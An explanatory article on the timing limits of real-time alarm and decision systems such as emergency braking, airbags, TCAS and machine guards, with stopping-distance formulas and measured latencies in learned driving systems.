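# AI systems that must respond in milliseconds: the safety limits of automatic alarms and decisions

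## What are real-time alarm and decision systems, and where are they used?

A real-time alarm or decision system takes in sensor data, judges whether something dangerous is happening, and responds within a time limit that depends on how fast the danger develops. Examples include airbag controllers, automatic emergency brakes, collision-avoidance units in airliners, implanted defibrillators, the relays that protect power lines, and programs that trade on stock exchanges. Some of these systems alert or advise a person, while others act alone because the harm would be done before anyone understood what was happening. Most older systems follow fixed rules that engineers wrote in full. Newer ones increasingly rely on machine learning, at least for recognising what the sensors have picked up.

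### From sensor to brake

eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, part of the online US Code of Federal Regulations, prescribes a test in which a car drives at 50 km/h past two parked cars and a child-sized mannequin moves out from behind them at a walking pace of 5 km/h. At the tightest permitted spacing, the parked cars hide the mannequin until it is a little over 2 metres from the line that the middle of the moving car will follow. The mannequin covers that distance in about 1.6 seconds, while the car travels 22 metres. The car must avoid hitting the mannequin without anyone touching the brake pedal.

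Inside the car, a camera (often together with a radar) delivers new data many times a second. Software searches each image for shapes that look like people and estimates how far away they are and how they are moving. Because a single image is weak evidence, the software usually waits for a few more that agree. It then projects the paths of the car and the child forward and computes the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. If the paths cross and the time to collision falls below a threshold, the system warns the driver and commands braking, but the car starts to slow only after pressure builds up in the brakes.

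A hard stop on a dry road, at around 9 m/s², takes about 11 metres from this speed. That is half the available distance, so everything before the brakes take hold must happen within roughly 0.8 seconds.

Those 0.8 seconds are the *time budget*, the time between the first detectable sign of danger and the deadline. The *deadline* is the latest moment at which a response can still prevent the harm. Sensing, computing, deciding and acting must all fit within the budget. *Latency* is the time the system actually takes, from the event to its response. If the latency exceeds the budget by a tenth of a second, the car is still moving at about 18 km/h when it reaches the child.

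### Hints, alarms and automatic interventions

A *hint* is advice that a person may use or ignore. An *alarm* is a signal that requires a person's attention and usually prompt action. An *automatic intervention* is an action the system takes without waiting for a person. A hint or alarm has no effect until someone notices it, understands it and acts, so the time budget must allow for those steps.

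Collision alarms in airliners give pilots seconds, not milliseconds, to respond. US rules require airliners with more than 30 seats to carry TCAS II, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which tracks nearby aircraft through their radio transponders. According to a booklet by the US aviation regulator, the FAA, it gives a "traffic advisory" when the other aircraft is 20 to 48 seconds from the closest point of approach, depending on altitude, to help the pilots find that aircraft by eye. According to slides the FAA presented in 2024, crews must not manoeuvre in response to this advisory, which makes it close to a hint, although the spoken "Traffic, traffic" does draw attention. At 15 to 35 seconds, TCAS gives a "resolution advisory", which is plainly an alarm and recommends a vertical escape manoeuvre such as a climb or a descent. Its calculations allow the pilot five seconds to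 begin the manoeuvre, and 2.5 seconds to respond if the advisory later changes.

Automatic braking in a car leaves much less time for a warning. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 152* (2020), which many countries apply to passenger cars and which has since been amended, originally required a warning at least 0.8 seconds before the automatic braking if the obstacle was another car and the system could anticipate the collision that early. For a pedestrian crossing the road, the warning could come as late as the braking. This difference seems to have lasted, because GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R152* (2026) lists a January 2026 proposal, now withdrawn, to align the two rules.

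The US standard in the eCFR has a similar asymmetry. With a car ahead, the vehicle must warn the driver and "subsequently" brake, and some test runs include a press on the brake pedal one second after the warning to simulate the driver's reaction. For pedestrians, the standard doesn't require the warning to come first, and no test run includes a press on the pedal. A warning that arrives together with the braking is hardly an alarm, because the driver can do little with it except understand why the car is slowing.

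Airbags must deploy too quickly for an alarm to be of any use. In a 30 mph crash into a barrier, about 50 milliseconds pass between impact and full deployment, according to Work Truck's *Occupant Safety Systems Moving Beyond Air Bags and Seat Belts*. The bag takes about 30 milliseconds to inflate, which leaves 20 for the sensors to determine what kind of crash it is. The supplier Bosch claims that its own controllers decide faster. Irwin's *Bosch Marks 40 Years of Airbag ECUs* reports that they take 10 milliseconds to tell a severe collision from a jumped kerb or a bump into a parked car. That is a manufacturer's figure, but it is in line with NHTSA's *Advanced Air Bag Inflator and Crash Sensor Testing*, a series of US government sled tests in which the first inflator stage had a timing of 12 milliseconds.

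### Why real time does not mean fast

In engineering, a "real-time" system is one that reliably responds before its deadline. TCAS interrogates a threatening aircraft only once a second, which is slow for a computer, but it is still a real-time system because it has many seconds in which to respond. A system that is fast on average can still miss its deadlines. If one pedestrian detector takes 20 milliseconds on most images and a full second on a few, while another always takes 200 milliseconds, the second is the better choice for the car above, because the first will respond too late whenever a child appears in one of its slow images.

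Buttazzo (2024), in *Bridging AI with Real-Time Systems*, makes the same point about neural networks in self-driving cars: a correct prediction that comes too late can make the system fail. He sees a gap in the tools, because developers built the common AI frameworks and accelerator chips for uses in which timing hardly matters. A network that has started processing one input normally finishes it, even if something more urgent comes up.

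Engineers call a deadline *hard* if missing it once may cause harm, and *soft* if a late result is only less useful. A route suggestion has a soft deadline, since the driver only has to take a detour if it appears after the turn. An airbag has a hard deadline. Deploying late can be worse than not deploying at all, because the occupant has moved further forward by then, and the US road-safety agency NHTSA warns that an airbag can seriously or fatally injure someone who is too close when it begins to deploy.

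Emergency braking falls somewhere between the two. Missing the deadline can kill, but late braking still reduces the impact speed, and regulators take this into account. Under the original United Nations text, a passenger car approaching a stationary car at 40 km/h had to stop in time, but one approaching at 60 km/h could still hit it at up to 35 km/h.

### Errors in both directions, and the safe state

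A *miss* is a real danger to which the system responds too late or not at all. A *false alarm* is an alarm when there is no danger, and a *false activation* is an automatic intervention when there is no danger. The distinction between the last two matters because a person can disregard a false alarm but has no time to prevent a false activation.

The US braking standard in the eCFR tests both for failing to brake and for braking unnecessarily. In the runs that test for unnecessary braking, the car drives at 80 km/h towards a steel plate of the sort road crews lay over trenches, and then through a gap between two stationary cars. The system must add less than 0.25 g (a quarter of the acceleration of gravity) to the driver's own braking, so a car that brakes lightly without need still passes.

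Airbag designers face a similar choice. According to NHTSA, frontal airbags are generally designed to deploy in crashes equivalent to hitting a fixed barrier at 8 to 14 mph or more. In milder crashes, the seat belt may be enough protection. Lowering the threshold would deploy airbags in a few more dangerous crashes, but also in crashes where people did not need them.

When a system is unsure or has failed, its options depend on whether it has a *safe state*, a condition it can enter at any time in which it does no further harm. A saw or a press can stop, but an airliner in flight cannot, and a defibrillator that has shut down cannot help a patient whose heart has gone into a lethal rhythm. Automatic emergency braking is a borderline case. The US standard requires a warning light to notify the driver when the system detects a fault, and the loss of automatic braking is tolerable only because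 somebody is still driving the car.

### Fixed rules, learned perception and learned decisions

TCAS is an example of a fixed-threshold system. According to the FAA, it mainly uses the distance to the other aircraft divided by the closing speed, with a similar calculation for altitude. Between 5,000 and 10,000 feet, the thresholds are 40 seconds for a traffic advisory and 25 seconds for a resolution advisory. Two aircraft closing at 480 knots therefore trigger the first at about 5.3 nautical miles and the second at about 3.3, provided that the altitude test is also met.

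People can check such a rule by hand and find cases it misses. If one aircraft is 0.4 nautical miles behind another and closing at 20 knots, the formula gives 72 seconds and no advisory, although the two are uncomfortably close. The designers therefore added a minimum distance, which is 0.55 nautical miles for a resolution advisory in that altitude band. Below that distance, the range test is met at any closing speed.

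Nobody has managed to write a comparable rule for what a pedestrian looks like in a camera image, so developers train a neural network on many labelled images until it recognises people it has never seen before. Its output then feeds rules of the older kind, which use distance and speed to brake below a set threshold. Buttazzo describes a research design along these lines, in which a laser scanner locates objects around the vehicle, a fixed rule puts the nearest ones first, and a neural network processes the camera image of each in that order.

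A learned system has no complete specification of correct behaviour. For the TCAS formula, an engineer can state the right output for every possible input. The pedestrian detector must report a pedestrian whenever one is in the street, but its input is pixels, and nobody can list all the images that should count as showing a pedestrian. It can therefore be tested only on a sample of cases. The pedestrian tests in the eCFR use an adult and a child mannequin on a dry road, without rain or fog, in light of at least 2,000 lux or at most 0.2 lux. Dusk and most street lighting fall between those limits. The introduction to the United Nations regulation says that the approval process cannot cover all traffic conditions and that the required performance is not achievable in all of them.

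In a learned decision system, the network's output is the action itself, such as a brake or steering command in a car whose network was trained on recorded driving. There is no separate threshold for an inspector to read, and often no written standard for when the system should have braked. The definitions of latency, deadline and budget still apply. But engineers cannot have the same confidence in such a system as in TCAS, whose rules they can check one by one.

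### Eight uses compared

The table gives figures for the three uses described above and only a rough scale for the other five, whose exact limits vary with the equipment, the patient or the distance to the earthquake.

| Use | Typical time budget | Response | Can a person take part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airbag | About 50 milliseconds from impact to full bag in a 30 mph barrier crash (Work Truck) | Automatic intervention: inflates the bag | No |
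| Grid protection relay | A small fraction of a second | Automatic intervention: opens a circuit breaker to cut off a fault | No, only in restoring supply afterwards |
| Machine guard | A fraction of a second, depending on the distance from the guard to the moving part | Automatic intervention: stops the machine | No |
| Automated trading | Often far below a second for a single order | Automatic intervention: places or cancels orders | Not in the single order; a person can set limits and halt the program |
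| Emergency braking | About 0.8 seconds before the brakes must bite, for a child stepping out at 50 km/h (calculated from the test layout in the eCFR) | Alarm and automatic intervention | Sometimes with a car ahead, hardly with a pedestrian |
| Implanted defibrillator | Seconds | Automatic intervention: delivers a shock | No, the patient may be unconscious |
| Earthquake warning | Seconds to tens of seconds, longer far from the source | Alarm; in some places also automatic intervention, such as stopping trains | Yes, for something simple like taking cover |
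| Aircraft collision avoidance | 15 to 35 seconds before closest approach, at the resolution advisory (FAA) | Hint, then alarm | Yes, the pilot flies the manoeuvre |

Many products sold as "millisecond" AI do not belong in the upper rows, however fast their software is. For example, a surveillance camera's network may flag a person on a railway track within 30 milliseconds. If the system only displays a message on a screen, a guard has to look up, check the picture and telephone someone who can stop the train, so the response comes a minute or more later. The latency that matters for safety runs from the person stepping onto the track to the train braking, and making the network ten times faster would shorten it by at most 27 milliseconds.

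## How much time does a dangerous situation allow?

For a moving car, the deadline follows from speed, distance and braking strength, and it is the same whether a fixed rule or a neural network controls the brakes. A car travelling at speed v covers a distance v·t in the time t before its brakes take hold. Under constant braking a, it then stops in v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2, which adds v²/(2a). The stopping distance is therefore

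v·t + v²/(2a)

A vehicle moving at 80 km/h (22.2 m/s) and braking at 9 m/s² travels 27.4 metres before it stops. Every tenth of a second of latency before braking adds 2.2 metres. Doubling the speed doubles the distance travelled during the latency but quadruples the braking distance.

### What late braking costs

Suppose a car would just stop short of an obstacle if it braked at the last possible moment, but its brakes take hold a time d too late. By then it has used up v·d of the braking distance it needed, and v²/(2a) − v·d is left. Braking over a distance s reduces the square of the speed by 2·a·s. At the obstacle, the square of the speed is therefore v² − 2·a·(v²/(2a) − v·d), which simplifies to 2·a·v·d, and the impact speed is

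√(2·a·v·d)

This holds as long as the car is already braking when it hits the obstacle, so d must be shorter than v/(2a), or 1.2 seconds at 80 km/h. With a longer delay, the car hits at full speed. The formula is slightly simplified because real brakes build up force gradually.

If a car travelling at 80 km/h could just avoid a crash by braking immediately, braking 150 milliseconds later would cause an impact at about 28 km/h. A delay of only 15 milliseconds would still cause an impact at about 9 km/h, which is almost a third of the speed for a tenth of the delay.

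| Brakes take hold late by | Impact speed from 50 km/h | From 80 km/h | From 120 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 ms | 7 km/h | 9 km/h | 11 km/h |
| 50 ms | 13 km/h | 16 km/h | 20 km/h |
| 150 ms | 22 km/h | 28 km/h | 34 km/h |
| 500 ms | 40 km/h | 51 km/h | 62 km/h |

The first milliseconds of delay matter most because a braking car loses more speed in each metre as it slows. It loses the same amount of speed every second, but spends longer in each successive metre. When braking from 80 km/h, it loses about 1.5 km/h in the first metre and 15 km/h in the last. If it starts braking late, it misses the end of its braking distance, where it would have lost the most speed per metre.

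Measuring a crash by its impact speed makes short delays look somewhat worse than they are. Crash energy grows with the square of the speed and in direct proportion to the delay, so the hundredth millisecond of delay adds as much energy as the first.

### A safe gap between two cars

When the obstacle is another moving car, the distance available depends on what its driver does next. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, worked out how far a car must stay behind another so that it never hits it from behind. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, assumes that the front car suddenly brakes hard and that the rear car needs some time to respond. The minimum gap is

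v·ρ + ½·A·ρ² + (v + A·ρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v is the speed of the rear car and u that of the front car. The response time is ρ (the Greek letter rho), and A is the strongest acceleration the rear car might apply during that time. Afterwards the rear car brakes with at least b, while the front car brakes with at most B.

The model assumes that the rear car accelerates while the one ahead brakes, because the rear car may be doing anything until it responds. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the model, identifies full acceleration as the worst case.

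In an illustrative case, two cars are travelling at 80 km/h, and A is 2 m/s², b is 6 m/s² and B is 9 m/s². The rear car needs a gap of 17 metres if it responds in a tenth of a second, 29 metres if it takes half a second and 45 metres if it takes a full second. Even with an instant response it would need 14 metres, because it brakes less hard than the car in front.

Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors prove by induction that a car following this rule never hits the one ahead. A collision can only happen after the gap has fallen below the safe distance. When the gap first falls below that distance, the rear car still has ρ seconds before it must brake, and the formula ensures that braking by then prevents a crash. The same argument applies to the next dangerous situation.

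The proof fails if the front car brakes harder than B, and the rear car cannot determine how hard that car can brake. A higher B covers more cases but requires larger gaps. With an infinite B, the model treats every car ahead as stationary, which requires a gap of 56 metres in the example. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that this prevents normal traffic. They want regulators to set these values. They also expect a robotic car to have a shorter response time than a human driver, but the proof requires a maximum for ρ, which is harder to establish than an average.

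When two cars drive towards each other in the same lane, the gap between them must cover the response and braking distances of both. With the values above and both cars at 80 km/h, that is about 113 metres. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a case study in formal verification, states safety theorems for cars travelling in the same direction and for oncoming cars.

### Guards around machines

A car has to cope with whatever distance the road leaves it. In a factory, engineers can measure how long a machine takes to stop and then choose the distance. The standard ISO 13855 tells them how far from the danger a sensor must be, and its long-standing formula is

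S = K·T + C

K is the speed at which a person approaches. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) uses the standard's values of 2,000 mm/s for a reaching hand and 1,600 mm/s for a walking person. T is the time from when the sensor trips until the machine is safe. C allows for how far a hand can get past the sensor before tripping it. For a light curtain, which is a row of light beams across an opening, C = 8 × (d − 14) mm, where d is the size in millimetres of the smallest object the curtain reliably detects.

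Suppose a light curtain detects objects of 30 millimetres and the whole system takes 0.25 seconds to stop a press. At a hand speed of 2,000 mm/s, the minimum distance S between the curtain and the danger zone is 500 + 128 = 628 millimetres. According to *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from the safety equipment maker Pilz, engineers may recalculate with 1,600 mm/s when the first result exceeds 500 millimetres, as long as they keep the distance at 500 or more. This reduces S to 528 millimetres. If the factory replaces the curtain with a camera system that takes 100 milliseconds longer, the boundary must move out by another 160 millimetres, even if both detect hands equally well.

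The current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), replaces C with a "reaching distance" and, according to Pilz, adds a supplement for things like measurement error and weakening brakes. For mobile machines, a further term covers the machine's own travel, including acceleration while the control system is still responding, much like the worst case in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety. Engineers who measure T must use the longest of ten measurements. The standard does not cover people who run, jump or fall towards the machine.

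US law uses a simpler formula for mechanical presses. OSHA's *Machine Guarding eTool*, a guide from the US workplace-safety agency, gives the legal minimum distance between the sensor and the hazard as 63 inches (1.6 metres) per second times the stopping time of the press. OSHA notes that this leaves out several factors that an industry standard includes, among them the response times of the sensor and the controls. If the press takes 200 milliseconds to stop and the electronics take another 50 to respond, the legal formula puts the sensor about 8 centimetres too close because of the electronics' delay alone.

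Stopping the machine usually takes longer than reacting to the danger. In *Safe physical HRI* (2019), a robot took 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.43 to stop, during which a walking person covers 0.85 metres. A configuration in *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) reacts in 0.004 seconds and stops in another 0.1, which reduces the distance to 0.17 metres. If the first robot reacted as quickly as the second but still took 0.43 seconds to stop, the person would cover 0.69 metres.

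The calculation is less certain when the machine has to balance. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* applies the formula to a walking robot whose stopping time depends on its balancing software and on where it is in its stride. The robot can also walk towards the light curtain, so its speed adds to the person's. The paper therefore bases the distance on the worst stopping time measured and does not claim that the distance is certified.

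### Delay in a learned driver

The formulas so far cover a single stop, but a self-driving car must also correct its steering constantly, and old data can make those corrections wrong. Weng and Yun (2026), in *Multi-Resolution End-to-End Deep Neural Network...*, tested this in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator. Their end-to-end networks turned camera images and the car's speed directly into driving commands. The researchers simulated a delay by keeping the previous command in force for a set time before the new one took effect. They ran each combination of network, image resolution and delay 12 times, covering two routes in each of two towns at three traffic densities.

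With delays of up to 100 milliseconds, the cars completed 92 to 100% of their runs and collided in 0 to 25%. Performance fell sharply around 150 milliseconds. One full-resolution network still completed 11 of 12 runs at that delay but collided in 7, so measuring only route completion would have missed most of the decline. At 200 milliseconds, no configuration completed more than one run in 12, and the cars collided in 83 to 100% of runs.

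Unstable steering is a likelier cause of such a drop than stopping distance. At 50 km/h, going from 100 to 150 milliseconds adds only 0.7 metres to the stopping distance, too little to explain the drop. But a car that corrects for where it was a moment ago overshoots, and its next correction comes late too. The full-resolution network's lane crossings also suggest unstable steering. They rose from about 10 per route at 100 milliseconds to 67 at 150, although the results varied very widely between runs.

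The result shows that a learned driver can go from nearly normal to useless within 100 milliseconds of added delay, but it does not establish 150 milliseconds as a general limit for self-driving cars. For delays of 100 milliseconds or more, the researchers also lengthened the interval between commands to match. The cars therefore acted on older images and acted less often, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Twelve runs is also a small sample, and all the networks were versions of one design. Weng and Yun list irregular delays, real hardware and real vehicles as open questions.

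Processing smaller images reduced the delay, but the cars went through more red lights. At three-quarters resolution and a 50-millisecond delay, they went through 42 in 12 runs, compared with 14 at full resolution and a 100-millisecond delay. A version that switched to full resolution only near traffic lights went through 15 and had no collisions, but the experimenters gave it the locations of the lights.

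Old data can also hide the danger. Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LAVQA*, simulated a car that asks a remote operator whether to merge or turn. A program acted as the operator, estimating the risk of a collision from an outdated view of the scene and calling off the manoeuvre if the risk exceeded 30%. In a right turn, a latency of 100 milliseconds made the estimated risk cross this threshold 0.29 seconds later, and a latency of 200 milliseconds made it cross 0.75 seconds later. At 300 milliseconds or more, the estimated risk never crossed the threshold before the crash.

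The alarm therefore came later than the delay alone would suggest, probably because predictions from old positions are least accurate when a car is just starting to turn. With a 200-millisecond delay, the cars collided in all merges and 81% of right turns. When the program allowed for the delay by projecting the scene forward, they collided in 16% of merges and 9% of right turns. With a 400-millisecond delay and the same correction, they still collided in 66% of merges and 73% of right turns. The reported collision rates start at 200 milliseconds, so it is unclear how many crashes would have happened without any delay.

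### Hazards that appear late

In those experiments, the delay was inside the system or on its link to an operator. A hazard may also come into view late, and *OnCue* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) varied how late. It inserted pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles into recorded traffic, hidden at first behind other vehicles or outside the open road area. The expected collision came 1, 2 or 3 seconds after the hazard first became visible. These times are based on the reference car used to set up each scene. The planners being tested could drive differently from that car, so they may have had more or less time.

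More time helped PDM-Closed, a planner that generates several possible paths and chooses among them. Its collision rate with cyclists fell from 59.1% with a 1-second window to 5.5% with 3 seconds. But LatentDriver, a learned planner, collided more often when it had more time. In 29 of the cyclist scenes, it avoided the collision when given 1 second but not when given 3.

Ma and colleagues found that when the system avoided those short-window collisions, it was typically about a second ahead of the reference car and had probably passed before the cyclist arrived. With 3 seconds available, its median peak braking in the same scenes was zero. Avoiding a collision at a short window therefore doesn't necessarily show that the system responded well, or at all. The comparison is imperfect because the hidden road users also had to move faster in the short-window scenes.

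The study also used a search program to check whether a collision could still be avoided after the hazard appeared. The program found at least one safe manoeuvre in 484 tests. When the response began 0.3 seconds later, 15% of those tests no longer had one, and with a 0.5-second delay the share rose to 22%. These percentages may well be higher in practice, because the program had advance information about how everyone else would move.

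### What lengthens the budget

If D is the distance to the danger when it first becomes detectable, rearranging the stopping-distance formula gives the time available before the brakes must take hold:

t = D/v − v/(2a)

For the child stepping out 22 metres ahead of a car at 50 km/h, this gives the 0.8 seconds calculated earlier. Driving a fifth slower, at 40 km/h, lengthens the available time by about two-thirds, to almost 1.4 seconds. At 30 km/h it is about 2.2 seconds, and at 60 km/h only 0.4. On a wet road that allows just 5 m/s² of braking, a car at 50 km/h would have 0.2 seconds.

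Earlier sensing also allows more time to respond, as does greater distance, which is why places far from an earthquake's source get more warning. At 50 km/h, each extra metre between the car and the child at first detection adds 72 milliseconds, so a better view past parked cars can gain more time than a faster processor.

Ma and colleagues compared the effects of a better view and a lower speed in 61 pedestrian tests, chosen because the search had found no safe manoeuvre after the pedestrian appeared. A simple car-following program hit the pedestrian every time, which was almost inevitable given how the tests were chosen. Making the obstructing objects transparent to the program cut its collision rate to 7%. A version that drove more slowly, without the better view, had a collision rate of 12%, but it covered only 24 metres of clear road in four seconds, compared with 41.

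LatentDriver hit 74% of the pedestrians with or without the better view, possibly because it considers only a limited area around the car. The researchers then retrained it on recorded driving and examples of safe manoeuvres. In the 484 avoidable tests, it hit the hazard 24% of the time, compared with 78% for a version retrained on recorded driving alone. Part of the improvement came from driving more slowly. However, its collision rate was still 35 percentage points lower in a subset of tests where it travelled at least as far as the other version on a clear road.

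## Where does the delay come from, and can it be bounded?

In a real system, the response time consists of many separate delays, most of which vary from one moment to the next, whereas the formulas in the previous section treat it as a single known number. Recognising the danger is one of these delays, and in some systems it takes far less time than getting the picture out of the camera. To promise that a car will respond within half a second, engineers need an upper limit on the total delay. This limit is fairly easy to establish for a fixed rule on a simple processor, but much harder for neural networks that share a computer with dozens of other programs.

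### One camera frame, step by step

In *An Exposure-Time-Aligned Primary-Path Architecture for Autonomous-Driving ECUs*, Saito, Hagura and colleagues (2026) timed a driving computer that Sony Honda Mobility and Honda developed for production cars. A frame begins when the front camera's sensor is exposed to light. The image then travels to the computer, where a neural network extracts features from it. Another stage of the network combines these features with laser scanner and radar data into a view of the scene from above.

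Post-processing turns the result into a list of objects and lanes, and tracking links each object to the same object in earlier frames. A merging step adds the output of other programs, such as the one that reads traffic signs. A second neural network plans the car's path for the next five seconds, and a motion controller turns that path into steering and braking.

A frame takes 296 milliseconds on average to go from the shutter to the finished plan, within a budget of 350. A car at 50 km/h travels 4.1 metres in that time. In the case of the child stepping out from behind parked cars, this delay uses more than a third of the 0.8 seconds available. The 296 milliseconds don't include the motion controller or the time the brakes need to build up pressure.

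The number of frames per second is a poor guide to latency. A vehicle's computer that starts a new frame every 100 milliseconds and takes 300 milliseconds to process each one has about three frames in progress at once. It delivers ten plans a second, but each is based on the road as it was 300 milliseconds earlier.

Measurements on smaller machines show how the delay is divided. In *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (2026), a model car drove itself around a printed track of about 3 by 3 metres. Over 5,760 logged frames, the median time from camera to motor signal was 59.5 milliseconds. The neural network took only 2.5 of those, so even an infinitely fast network would have cut the delay by only about 4%. In *Catch Me If You Can* (2026), a robot's feedback loop took 71 milliseconds, 62 of which passed before the image reached the software.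 The same loop took 2 milliseconds in simulation, which involved no physical camera or machinery.

Mechanical parts can also add delay. *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation* (2026) attributes nearly 400 of the about 500 milliseconds of delay in a remotely driven vehicle to the camera and the steering. The researchers could not measure the steering delay directly, so they estimated it by subtracting the other delays from the total.

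| System | Camera | Neural network | Movement | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model car (*A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving*) | 27 ms | 2.5 ms | Not included | 60 ms (median) |
| Robot (*Catch Me If You Can*) | 62 ms | 2 ms | 1 ms | 71 ms |
| Remotely driven vehicle (*End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*) | 120 ms | None, a person drives | About 270 ms (estimate) | About 500 ms |

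The networks in the table are small, and detecting objects in three dimensions all around a car takes far more computing. In *Bandwidth-adaptive Cloud-Assisted 360-Degree 3D Perception for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a car's own computer produced only about five updates a second and did not meet the usual target of 100 milliseconds, even after the researchers had optimised the network.

These delays are difficult to measure because the camera, the computer and the motors often keep time with separate clocks, and an error between two clocks looks like latency. *Toward Real-Time VLAs* (2026) addresses this by filming a time code on a display together with a marker on the robot's moving arm. It reports about 66 milliseconds of delay outside the model: 18 from an offset in the camera's time stamps, 33 for reading out the image and 15 before the arm responded to a command.

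### Why average times mislead

The average total delay is the sum of the average times of every step, including the waiting between steps. Testing each program on its own misses that waiting. The medians, percentiles and maximum times of the steps do not add up to those of the total, because the slowest run of one step rarely coincides with the slowest run of another.

Even a correct average is a poor guide to safety. The model car's median was 59.5 milliseconds, but one frame in 20 took longer than 118.7, and the slowest took 308.1. The camera link never needed more than 44.1 milliseconds, so at least 264 milliseconds of the slowest frame's delay arose elsewhere. At ten frames a second, a delay that affects one frame in a thousand occurs on average every 100 seconds, or 36 times an hour. *COLA* (2023), an earlier study of two widely used driving systems, Baidu's Apollo and the open-source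 Autoware, identified these rare long delays, known as *tail latency*, as the key timing factor for safety.

The more steps a chain has, the more likely it is that at least one will be slow. If each of five steps is independently slow in one frame out of a hundred, almost 5% of frames contain at least one slow step.

Some of the delay is time spent waiting. In an early version of the Sony Honda computer, the merging step ran on a fixed cycle of 100 milliseconds. Data that arrived a millisecond too late had to wait 99 milliseconds for the next cycle, so the worst-case latency was the normal latency plus one full cycle. Saito and colleagues changed the merging step so that it starts as soon as all the main data from the same exposure have arrived. It uses the latest results from slower programs without waiting for new ones, and projects the objects forward to the time of the exposure.

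This removed one delay, but the cameras and the laser scanner must now take their measurements in step. When the engineers ran the system without this synchronisation, some programs overran their time and others stopped before finishing.

The change also does not help with a hazard that appears just after an exposure. The system uses an exposure only every 100 milliseconds, so a child who steps out just after one is not captured for almost that long. In that case, nearly 400 milliseconds pass before a plan can account for the child.

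Waiting time is harder to calculate when parts of the system run at different rates. In *Toward the Right Analytical Model and System Software for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Yano and Azumi (2026) describe a typical Autoware configuration in which object detection and tracking run on a 100-millisecond timer, vehicle control runs on a 30-millisecond timer, and the component that calculates the car's position has a 20-millisecond deadline. Data that just miss the perception timer and then the control timer can wait up to 130 milliseconds, not counting computing time. The control program also issues three or four commands between perception updates, all based on the same perception data.

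Sensors that sample at different rates can also distort the system's picture of its surroundings. If a camera image and a laser scan are taken 50 milliseconds apart, a cyclist crossing at 20 km/h moves 28 centimetres between them. Software that treats the two as simultaneous may produce a blurred position or, in a bad case, detect two cyclists.

### How long can a computation take?

*Worst-case execution time* is the longest time a computation can take on given hardware. For a short program on a simple processor, engineers can derive it without running the program. They find the longest path through the code, set a maximum number of passes for every loop and add up the time the processor needs for each instruction. The result is a true upper limit if their model of the processor is correct.

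Neural networks seem well suited to this method, because many perform the same number of multiplications whether the image shows an empty road or a crowd. In *TrackFlood*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) timed three object detectors on an Nvidia computer for vehicles and robots. Each detector's running time changed by no more than 1%, even when the researchers manipulated the images so that it reported many more objects. But they had fixed the processor's clock speed for the test.

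In a car, the network shares its hardware with other software. Each of the two main processors in the Sony Honda computer runs more than 50 software components at once. These components compete for the cores, the AI accelerator and the connection to memory. A network that takes 20 milliseconds when it runs alone may take much longer when another network is using the accelerator or when several programs are moving images through memory.

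Graphics processors make the delay harder to bound because the classical methods model only the main processor, leaving out the accelerator and memory traffic. To guarantee a limit, engineers would have to assume that every program interferes as much as possible at the same moment. Yano and Azumi consider such a single limit far too pessimistic to be useful. Engineers commonly take the slowest run in testing and add a safety margin instead, but the result can be lower than the true worst case.

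### Replacing the limit with a probability

*Probabilistic worst-case execution time* replaces the single limit with a curve. For each duration, the curve gives an upper bound on the probability that a run takes longer. Engineers can then choose the duration at which this bound matches the failure rate they will accept. A computation that runs ten times a second and exceeds 80 milliseconds at most once in a billion runs will do so at most about once in 28,000 hours of driving.

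Confirming such a figure by counting alone would take about three billion runs without a single overrun, or nine and a half years at ten runs a second. Engineers therefore extrapolate from the slowest runs they have measured. This is sound only if the tests included the conditions that make the system slow.

The published times for the Sony Honda computer have a standard deviation of 15 milliseconds, which puts the 350-millisecond budget 3.6 standard deviations above the average. If the times followed a bell curve, about one frame in 6,000 would exceed the budget, or one every ten minutes. The real tail may be much shorter or longer. Saito and colleagues measured the times in stationary and predefined situations, and they expect more variation in traffic, where there are more objects and lanes to process. They leave a formal upper limit to future work.

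In traffic, slow runs can also share a cause, which is a more basic objection to treating them as chance events. Suppose one frame in a thousand overruns its time limit. If overruns were independent, three in a row would occur once in a billion frames. But if a crowded crossing caused the first overrun, the crowd will still be there a tenth of a second later, and three in a row may be almost as common as one. Delays would also be most frequent where there are the most people to hit.

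Yano and Azumi therefore want to separate the two causes. A model would calculate the workload directly from the scene, for example from the number of objects, and use probabilities only for the remaining variation from the hardware. They list this as an open problem.

### Theory and deployed systems

Their survey describes a wider gap between the mathematics of real-time systems and the software in actual vehicles. The classical theory gives each task its own deadline. In Autoware, the scheduler starts hundreds of small functions, but the safety requirement applies to the whole chain from sensor to brake, so the chain can be late even if every function finishes on time.

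ROS 2, the robotics framework on which Autoware runs, complicates the timing further. Its scheduler runs on top of the operating system's scheduler, so both affect what runs next. Its messaging layer runs additional threads that use the same processor cores but are missing from the timing models. A function can also send its result at any point while it is running, whereas the models assume that it does so at the end.

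Researchers have methods for most of these problems individually. According to a survey by Yano and Azumi, a driving system has to satisfy six timing requirements at once, including limits on total latency, data age and the time difference between sensors, and no existing analysis covers all six. They conclude that occasional missed deadlines cannot be ruled out, so the vehicle needs an emergency manoeuvre that still works when one occurs. Both work at the driving-software company TIER IV as well as at a university, which gives some weight to their account of how deployed systems behave. But they do not report how often deadlines are missed in practice.

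Engineers can therefore put firm limits on the delay of individual parts, such as a fixed-size network on dedicated hardware. For a complete driving system on shared hardware, they rely on measurements, an estimated probability of missing the deadline, and a fallback for when that happens. The estimate depends on how representative the tests were.

### Distant objects before near ones

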